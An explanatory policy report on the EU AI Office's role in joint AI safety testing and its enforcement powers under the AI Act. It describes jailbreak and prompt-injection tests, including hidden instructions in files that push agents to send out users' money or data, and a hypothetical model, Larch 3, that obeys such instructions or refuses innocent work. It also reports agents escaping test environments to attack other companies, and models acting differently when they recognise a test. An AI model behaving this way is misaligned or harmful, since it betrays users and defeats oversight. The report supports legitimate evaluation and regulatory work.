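Companies that follow the Code already have to describe their evaluations to the AI Office. In the Tech Policy Press article *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) proposed that they do so in a form that other governments can also use. He wanted the AI Office to publish a common template before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and to align it with the Network's emerging consensus.

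Each company would state who evaluated its model, which version they tested and what access they had. It would also report how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, which statistics they used, which hazards they covered and what limitations they knew of. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use this summary to decide whether the evaluation met the regulator's own standards, without repeating the evaluation. The EU's format might spread because it would cost companies less than preparing a different report for each country.

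Christoph acknowledged that countries wanting to build their own AI industries may prefer domestic rules, even at a higher cost, because these help them develop local expertise. He also acknowledged that different testing methods can reveal different risks, so he proposed standardising only the reports and letting evaluators choose their methods.

Even with that concession, companies could learn to write for the template, which is the most serious problem. If companies must list which hazards the evaluators covered, they can run a weak test for each one and fill in every box. The report would look complete and be easy to compare with others, but regulators would learn little about the model. ISED's post, which is not a reply to Christoph, warns more generally that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The post nevertheless predicts that templates will become more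 common, and its own minimum contents for a report overlap heavily with his.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has a related concern about tests of complete AI systems, whose results depend heavily on where and how people use the system. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls for shared reporting standards that permit comparison "without oversimplifying context". A short set of required facts with room for explanation might satisfy all three authors. There is no public record of the AI Office adopting Christoph's template.

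## What did the AI Office do in the joint tests?

The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office has no documented role in the first, contributed comments and analysis to the second, and ran models in the third. All three took place before the Commission could fine a provider. In each exercise, the members cared more about testing their own methods than about the models' scores.

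### The pilot, November 2024

For the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes used three existing benchmarks, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's safety institute. GSM8K contains school maths word problems. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer, so it can show whether a model invents answers. MMMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages.

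*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each member did in the Network's tests. It reports that the US institute ran MMMLU in 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Korea AISI noted that the pilot showed testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

The pilot's report names only the three lead institutes, according to Adan and colleagues. Other members contributed "input", but the report doesn't identify them, so the AI Office may have commented on the plans or the results. In its notice before the launch meeting, the European Commission mentioned the pilot but claimed a role for the AI Office only in the Joint Statement. The Office therefore probably had no significant part in the pilot.

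Other accounts of who led the Network's testing don't include the EU either. Korea AISI lists the US, the UK, Singapore and Japan as the lead countries from November 2024. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes Singapore as co-lead of the testing track.

### Ten languages, February 2025

In the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, the members tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger of the exercise's two parts, which covered Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

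The English test set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The members added more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and a third model marked the answers. Speakers of each language then marked the answers themselves, accepting those that were relevant and did not enable harm.

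One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which was which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking.

The automated marks were less reliable than these averages suggest. In six of the ten languages, the marking model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers, and in Japanese it disagreed on 18.9%. The disagreements most often arose when the tested model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of hair from a named man asked about testing its DNA. The tested model explained what such a test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The marking model accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected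 it because the details seemed to encourage the user.

English and French were the only official EU languages among the ten tested, so the exercise produced no evidence about the other 22, such as German, Spanish and Polish. The other eight languages tested were Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the English tests. According to Adan and colleagues, France's institute, rather than the AI Office, reviewed the French answers and wrote the analysis.

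Vij and colleagues wrote that the members wanted a mix of languages with more and less data available, and that the institutes had fluent speakers of the ten they chose. Members could cover languages other than their own official ones, as Canada did with Cantonese and Farsi. The AI Office could presumably have offered another European language, but no source shows whether it did.

The Commission has a documented task in the second part of the exercise, which was about cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks. It ran the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench ten times each in English and ten times each in Korean, which produced 800 results. It also ran an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, which produced 130,000 results. Members then analysed the model's logs.

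Two published versions of the summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), differ on who helped. The version on the Japanese institute's website credits "input and analysis" to members including Australia, the US, Singapore and the European Commission, while the version on the Singaporean institute's website credits only the US and Singapore. The Japanese copy has more detail about the cybersecurity tests and may be a later edit. Neither version describes the Commission as running a model or designing a test.

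The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and Vij and colleagues both list the EU as a participant, but neither describes what it did. Vij and colleagues also list 46 individual contributors. Adan and colleagues estimated how many came from each institute, and their figures for the other members add up to 46, so the AI Office probably had no named contributor. Adan and colleagues rated the evidence for the AI Office's role as low.

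### AI agents, July 2025

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise as the largest the members had run. It tested AI agents, and all the members except the US took part. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and simulated tools for carrying them out. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. Averaged across languages, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%.

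The AI Office has no recorded task in this strand. English and French were again the only official EU languages included. The documented European work came from a member state, France, whose institute again handled the French, contributed tasks from an existing benchmark, ran the test on another model and rewrote the instructions for the marking model.

### How the cybersecurity strand worked

UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two openly available models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, a common way to practise computer security. The organiser hides a string of characters, called a flag, in a file or on a server. To find it, the agent might have to break a code or exploit a flaw in a program. These challenges are convenient for testers because software can check whether the agent has submitted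 the right flag.

The institutes used the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench and 79 tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. The agents could write and run Python programs and enter commands in Bash, a text interface for controlling a computer. The institutes recorded the agents' messages and actions in a common format, using the UK's Inspect software. They used a version of Cybench from CAISI, so the exercise relied on American code even though the US did not take part.

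The institutes first ran both benchmarks with the same settings to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each agent had ten attempts at every task, because a model may solve a task once and fail the next time. The agent could process up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The temperature was 0.7.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score, *zᵢ*, and chooses that token with a probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the model is about 6.2 times as likely to choose it at a temperature of 0.55, but only 2.4 times as likely at 1.15. A higher temperature can therefore lead an agent to try more varied approaches, including more bad ones.

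After the baseline runs, the institutes changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Baseline | What the institutes tried | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million, and smaller limits by calculation | The higher limit brought almost no extra successes |
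| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers by calculation | Uncertainty stopped falling much after five attempts |
| Instructions | Standard | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Python and Bash | Removing one or the other | No significant effect |

Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to identify what caused a difference in results. If an institute raised both the temperature and the token limit and the agent solved fewer tasks, the institute wouldn't know which change was responsible. But this method would not show whether two settings affect each other. For example, a high temperature might be less harmful when an agent has more tokens to recover from its mistakes.

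Seah and colleagues describe one exception, in which the institutes compared the different instructions at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7, with a separate baseline also at 1.0.

### What the tests found

The members compared the settings using HiBayES, a statistical framework from UK AISI. They chose a statistical model that grouped tasks by benchmark and estimated each setting's effect with a range of uncertainty. It also allowed the effect of temperature to differ between the two AI models. This mattered because temperature affected only one of them, which an average across both would have hidden.

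The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With standard instructions and a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Model F's success rates were 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Two institutes testing Model E with the same tools could therefore conclude that it was fairly good at hacking if they used only Intercode, or poor if they used only Cybench.

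Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, although it tried more than twice as many distinct actions. Model F was less sensitive to temperature, probably because two other settings limited it to the 64 most likely next tokens and excluded the least likely of those. Model E had no such restrictions, so a high temperature gave it more opportunities to choose something unhelpful.

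Three separate analyses in Seah and colleagues' report found that temperature affected Model E. In their summary, they reverse the labels and write that it affected Model F, which is probably a mistake.

The institutes saw almost no improvement when they doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million, even though Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. They also used the completed runs to calculate how many attempts would have succeeded under smaller limits, and found that both models made most of their gains before 1 million tokens. The comparison is incomplete because the institutes did not run Model F on Cybench with the 5 million limit.

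Two problems in the logs help explain why, and more tokens would not have solved either. In 55.3% of its attempts, Model E produced almost the same reasoning twice in a row, often repeating a plan that had already failed. This happened in only 3.6% of Model F's attempts. Model F was more likely to give up, which it did in about 40% of its failed attempts under the standard instructions.

Removing a tool made less difference than the members expected, because the agents found workarounds. Without Bash, an agent could run the same commands through a Python program. The models also used many more tokens when a tool was missing. On Intercode, Model F used about 120 times as many without the Python tool. The members concluded that a better test would remove Python from the computer altogether.

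Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These faults may have made the success rates too low, but they don't explain every failure, because in many of these cases a more capable model could still have found another way to the flag.

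Seah and colleagues concluded that testers should try out settings on a few tasks before a full evaluation, set a token limit high enough that raising it further brings little benefit, and check that every task is solvable. The evidence is limited because the institutes tested only two models and the uncertainty remained wide. They found that instructions and tools had no significant effect, but the tests could have missed smaller effects.

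### What the AI Office contributed

The European Commission said in July 2025 that the AI Office had a role in running the cybersecurity tests, and Seah and colleagues confirm this. The Commission also credited the Office with "deep technical expertise", though this is the Commission's own assessment.

Seah and colleagues wrote that after the baseline runs, "each AISI then varied different parameters". The AI Office was one of the three members running the models, so it presumably changed at least one setting, but the report doesn't say which. It might have tested different temperatures or removed the Python tool. The report also doesn't say whether the Office chose its variation or the UK assigned it.

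The members also divided up the analysis, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined the three members that had run the tests. Adan and colleagues credit the AI Office with analysing the agents' logs. No source attributes a particular finding to it, so the results on temperature and tokens are joint results.

Adan and colleagues estimated from the order of the names that four of the report's 70 contributors came from the AI Office, compared with 14 from Australia, 12 from Singapore and 11 from the UK. Some of the other contributors worked on the fraud and leaks strand, so the figures don't show how much of the cybersecurity work each institute did.

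UK AISI lists the European Commission only as a participant in the exercise, and no account names the AI Office as a leader. The report lists Singapore and the UK as leads, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan.

### "Execution without design"

In a November 2026 study mainly about evaluation in Africa, Adan and colleagues compared the members' roles across all three exercises. They argued that taking part in a test differs from controlling it, and they distinguished two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over what the test needs, such as computing power and access to the models.

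They coded 29 roles, one for each of the ten members in each exercise, except for the US in the third. In the summary below, "designed" means that a member contributed new parts to a test without leading it:

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Discussion and analysis | Ran models |
| Australia | Not documented | Designed and ran models | Designed and ran models |
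| Canada | Not documented | Translation and analysis | Translation and analysis |
| France | Not documented | Designed | Designed and ran models |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Translation and analysis |
| Kenya | Not documented | Language analysis | Designed |
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translation and analysis | Designed and ran models |
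| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Analysis | Did not take part |

The AI Office is the only member that ran models without credit for design. Adan and colleagues call running tests that others designed "execution without design". Kenya is in the opposite position, as it wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise but Singapore ran them.

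The coding correctly reflects that the AI Office led none of the exercises, but it is less convincing on design. Under the study's rules, a member helps design a test if it contributes new tasks, tools, measures or scoring instructions, or runs its own variations. South Korea received design credit in the third exercise after testing different temperatures and model sizes in the fraud and leaks strand. If the AI Office also varied a setting in the cybersecurity strand, as the report implies, it arguably deserves the same credit.

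The report has a section on South Korea's variations, which shows that South Korea designed them, but the AI Office's variation came from a shared list in a strand that the UK led. The report doesn't make clear whether the Office had a say in that list. If it had none, it ran a variation without designing one, which would be a reason to treat the two cases differently.

The choice matters because the AI Office is the only member in the "execution without design" category. Giving it credit for its variation would leave the category empty. If Adan and colleagues instead decided that changing a temperature setting is too minor to count as design, South Korea would lose its credit and join the AI Office in the category. A more cautious description is that the AI Office ran tests in one exercise and has no documented design role in any.

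Adan and colleagues use "none recorded" when the reports don't mention a role, but they warn that a member may still have had one. Reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than the other participants'. For example, the AI Office could have helped choose the benchmarks in a meeting that the published documents don't mention. The coding of members' roles also covers only the joint tests, so it leaves out the Office's work on the Joint Statement.

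The coding also doesn't show what the AI Office can do. Adan and colleagues worry about evaluators that depend on others for access to models and computing power, but they record the Office as having direct access in the third exercise. The models were openly available and Inspect is open source, so the Office, having run the tests once, could probably repeat them without the UK's help. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running models in any exercise, so it is harder to tell whether they could do the same.

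Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. The AI Office had direct access in July 2025 but did not lead a part. It could have led a strand on European languages, since the tests covered so few of them.

The Office may not have had another opportunity to take part in a joint test. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise up to October 2026, and no announcement of one has been found. UK AISI reported that the Network's main technical publication that year was its best-practice document, which is guidance rather than a joint test.

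## How do the AI Office's powers differ from those of the other members?

The AI Office ran its 2025 tests on models that anyone could download. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning the developer does not release the trained parameters, and an institute that wants to test one normally has to ask the developer for access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to give access and fine it for refusing. The other nine governments set up their institutes without such powers, although South Korea now has an AI law that includes fines.

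### From questions to fines

The mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents that the AI Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the provider complies. For example, if a provider reports that its new model can't plan a cyberattack, the Commission could ask for the test logs behind that claim. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, and the provider "shall supply" the information.

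If a provider's answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to test it.

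Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The provider may offer its own safeguards in talks with the AI Office. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

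The Act calls these steps "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a company:

- It broke the Act's rules.
- It failed to answer a request for information, or gave a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.
- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested.
- It failed to give access for an evaluation.

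The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The highest possible fine depends on *T*, its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than the fixed sum of €15 million. The fixed sum is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory have to pay €15 million, or three quarters of a year's sales. In practice, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

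Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office evaluates models and holds talks with providers, while the Commission as a whole issues formal requests and imposes fines. The officials who test a model therefore don't make the final decision on a fine.

The AI Office also enforces rules for some finished AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model. For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, as Mondaq explains. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such inspections for general-purpose models. Since 2 December 2026, the Office and national authorities have also shared responsibility for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The maximum fine for breaking that ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender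 violence pushback* (2026).

### What an evaluation would involve

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code, but leaves the details to further rules, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

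The regulation allows the Commission to demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, if the evaluation's purpose justifies it. This can include the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that run it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it.

The Network's own guidance describes a problem in which a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Evaluators who can only send questions and read the answers may not notice this. With access to the model's weights, they could also study its internal activity for signs that it is withholding something.

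The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do. If the provider could read the evaluators' questions, it could work out which weakness they suspected and change the model before they finished.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can take this step, which the regulation calls an interim measure, if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the initial evidence points to a breach of the Act. This is probably the fastest way for the Commission to stop a release, since it doesn't have to complete an evaluation first.

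A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission must also let the company see the evidence, while protecting other firms' secrets. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court.

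### What the Commission has used so far

Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission therefore can't yet fine a company for breaching these duties with a model released in, say, June 2025.

In the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which were discussions with companies about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as the Office's "first tool of choice". The Commission expected them to continue or even intensify after August 2026, with formal powers used where talking was not enough.

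The Commission first used those powers in late August, when it requested information from AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed them without naming the companies. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or taken part in the dialogues.

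Sources leave some doubt about whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them "legally binding", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that their title was "Simple request for information". For finished AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, has no such optional request. If the Commission sent the requests under Article 91, as Mondaq's account implies, the companies had to answer despite the title.

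Virkkunen said in November that the companies that received the safety questions had answered them. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had notified the Commission of incidents, as the Act requires, but that Virkkunen still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

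Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the Commission's questions an investigation, which is an overstatement. In November, Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possibility. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised on 24 November, urged the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. No public account up to early December describes the Commission using any of these stronger powers against a model provider. The Commission sent new information requests to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

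The escaped agents, which the companies were still testing, also raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to models before they are on the market. Some lawyers argue that it does not, according to Punto Informatico. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The outlet expected that this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

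### The other nine members

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI Office with the body that represents the UK. It found that both develop evaluations and watch for new risks, but only the AI Office supports the application of rules and investigates possible breaches.

The table extends the comparison to the whole Network. Except where it mentions South Korea's 2026 law, it describes the original arrangements, which later laws may have changed.

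| Member | Body and parent | Legal basis | Can it compel access to a model? | Can it sanction a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, in the European Commission | AI Act and a Commission decision | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Government policy | No | No |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Government programme | No | No |
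| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, a grouping of existing public bodies | Government decision | No | No, but national authorities enforce other parts of the AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a public agency for information technology | Government decision | No | No |
| Kenya | The government, with no separate institute at the launch | No AI law at the launch | No AI-specific power at the launch | No AI-specific power at the launch |
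| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | No | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research institute | AI Basic Act | No, but the science ministry can demand information | No, but the science ministry can impose fines |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, in the science and technology department | Government policy | No | No |
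| United States | CAISI, in the standards agency NIST | Commerce Department decision | No | No |

Several of these bodies have close ties to a ministry or regulator but don't have its powers. CAISI, for example, is in the same government department as the officials who control exports of advanced computer chips, but it can't use those controls to make a company hand over a model. Singapore's institute works closely with the regulator IMDA, whose legal powers mainly concern telecoms, media and personal data.

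### Is the EU the only enforcer?

South Korea also has enforcement powers over AI companies, which is the main reason to doubt the common claim that the EU is the Network's only enforcer. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires developers of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks. The science ministry can investigate companies, order them to correct violations, and fine them up to 30 million won (roughly €20,000), for example if they ignore such an order. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

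South Korea also has a law that it can enforce against AI developers, but its penalties are much weaker than the EU's. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €300 million in the EU and about €20,000 in South Korea. The Korean law also separates testing from enforcement more than EU law does. South Korea's institute in the Network does research and testing, while a ministry investigates and punishes violations.

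Japan has also had an AI law since 2025. It allows the government to look into harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no fines. According to Virkkunen, several US states were investigating the recent incidents by November 2026. Those states aren't members of the Network, and CAISI has no part in enforcing their laws.

France is a different case because the AI Act applies there too, and national authorities enforce its rules for most finished AI systems. Those authorities can punish breaches, but France's institute can't.

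As far as their founding arrangements show, the AI Office is the only body representing a Network member that both tests general-purpose models and enforces a law against the companies that make them. It would be too broad to say that the EU is the only enforcer among the member governments themselves.

### Does legal power come with technical capacity?

The AI Office needs testers to make full use of its legal powers. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given serious cause for concern. The Commission can also demand a model's weights, but it needs people with the expertise to use them.

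The institutes without legal powers were in a better position than the AI Office for the Network's first year and a half. Thurnherr and colleagues counted 16 models that UK AISI had evaluated by March 2025, and none that the AI Office had. The Office has since helped run one of the Network's joint tests.

The difference was still visible in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had prompted a debate about AI and cyberattacks. UK AISI had tested the model directly, but the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. A spokesperson welcomed the offer but could not yet say which EU body would receive the access or how it would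 be kept secure.

The Decoder concluded that the EU depended on companies volunteering access. This was true at the time, but the Commission has been able to demand access since August. The conclusion may still hold for models that are not yet on the market. Developers have voluntarily given UK AISI and CAISI access to some models before release. If, as its official said, the Commission doesn't apply the Act during testing, the AI Office has to ask for such access too. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office may learn of a model well before it can order a test.

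The AI Office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff just before enforcement began, close to the other counts of the AI Safety unit. The Office has much less funding than UK AISI started with, but the published totals don't show how much either body spends on testing models each year.

The Office is therefore buying some of its capacity from outside organisations. In November 2026, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* described a group of three organisations that will support it on cyber risks. The consultancy Capgemini leads the group, which also includes Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Their tasks include modelling how AI could help attackers, building evaluation tools, designing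 ways to check compliance, and carrying out technical assessments when the Office asks for them.

These on-demand assessments could help the most. If a new model appeared unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, the Office could call in specialists without first recruiting them. But ITPro gives no value for the contract, so it is hard to tell how many assessments the Office could afford. The contract also covers only cyber risks. Evaluating a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, for example, would require different expertise.

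ITPro suggested that the contract could lead to mandatory audits before companies release powerful models in the EU. This is speculation about future policy, since none of the articles on the Commission's powers requires a company to pass an audit before release. Capgemini says only that it will help the Office identify systemic risks and enforce existing duties.

LNE is also one of the public bodies that make up France's institute, so the AI Office is drawing on an organisation that already belongs to the Network through France. This may make it easier to share methods, though no source shows that the Commission chose LNE for that reason.

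Using outside testers for enforcement also raises questions about their independence. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with the model's provider, or any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a consultancy that builds products with AI companies' models could struggle to show that it is independent. Providers can also object to an expert. It isn't clear whether the consortium will act as an appointed expert in formal evaluations or only advise the Office, so these rules may not apply to all its work.

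The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a non-profit quoted by ITPro, has a similar concern. It argues that the project's success depends on whether the audit methods are rigorous, transparent and resistant to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A public laboratory such as LNE may reduce that risk, though it too could have contracts with AI companies.

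Virkkunen said that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even a well-staffed regulator could therefore miss an incident if it relied on companies' honest answers to its questions. The signatories of the open letter, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself, including claims about how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

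## What can a regulator do, and not do, in a voluntary network?

The AI Office can do most of what the other members do in the Network, but it may act differently on the same test result. A result that is only a research finding for a safety institute may also give the Office reason to suspect that a company has broken the law.

### A model that obeys hidden instructions

Suppose UK AISI, Singapore's institute and the AI Office jointly test Larch 3, an invented model from an invented Canadian company, Larch. Larch has published the model's weights, so the testers download the model and have it work as an office assistant. In each of 100 tasks, a user asks for something innocent, such as a summary of a supplier's invoice. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank details to an outside address.

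Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Larch 3 follows the hidden line in 62 tasks and ignores it in 30. In the other 8, it refuses the whole task, including the innocent part. The case resembles a scenario in the Network's third exercise, for which Seah and colleagues took 38 tasks from two public prompt injection benchmarks.

### What an institute without legal powers may do

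UK AISI can tell Larch about the weakness, send it the logs and suggest a fix. It can also publish the result, perhaps after a delay so that criminals don't learn of the weakness before Larch has dealt with it. If Larch releases a new version, UK AISI can test that too, but it would need some new tasks because Larch might have trained the new version on the original 100.

Larch can ignore all of this, because UK AISI can't make it answer questions or withdraw the model. People who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it. UK AISI may also decide to do nothing, since the Network's mission statement doesn't oblige members to follow up on a result.

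The AI Office can take the same informal steps. The AI Act provides for a "structured dialogue" with a company before the Commission makes a formal request. But the Office must also consider whether Larch has met its legal duties. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so no national authority could enforce them if the Office did not act.

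### Does the AI Act cover the model?

The Office would have to establish which duties apply to Larch 3 and who is responsible for them. The testers might have downloaded a copy that another firm had modified. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, so Larch would probably remain the only provider. But the test might reveal little about Larch's own work, because the other firm's changes could have caused the weakness.

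Larch might then claim the Act's open-source exemption. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. Larch could therefore lose the exemption if its licence banned some companies from using the model, even though anyone could download the weights.

The exemption is also narrow. It frees a provider from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from preparing information for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. Larch would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

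None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The Act's main indicator of that risk is the amount of computing used in training. As Christoph explains, the threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). If Larch used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, its model would be above the threshold. Larch could argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission could reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

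The outcome could depend on how Larch 3 is classified. If it is open source and doesn't pose systemic risk, obeying hidden instructions probably doesn't breach any of Larch's remaining duties as a model provider. The Office would then have much the same options as UK AISI, unless Larch also sold a finished assistant based on the model, since other parts of the Act could apply to that assistant.

If Larch 3 poses systemic risk, Larch must test it against attacks, assess the risks and reduce them. The Office would still have to connect the weakness to large-scale harm. An assistant that leaks one user's bank details causes a crime, but doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk. The Office's case would be stronger if thousands of companies had given the model access to their payment systems and a single malicious document could reach all of them.

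### Is the joint result good enough as evidence?

The Act's articles on enforcing the rules for these models don't mention joint tests by foreign institutes, but they don't prevent the Office from using a joint result as a reason to ask questions. It could ask Larch whether it had tested for hidden instructions, what it had found and why it had released the model anyway.

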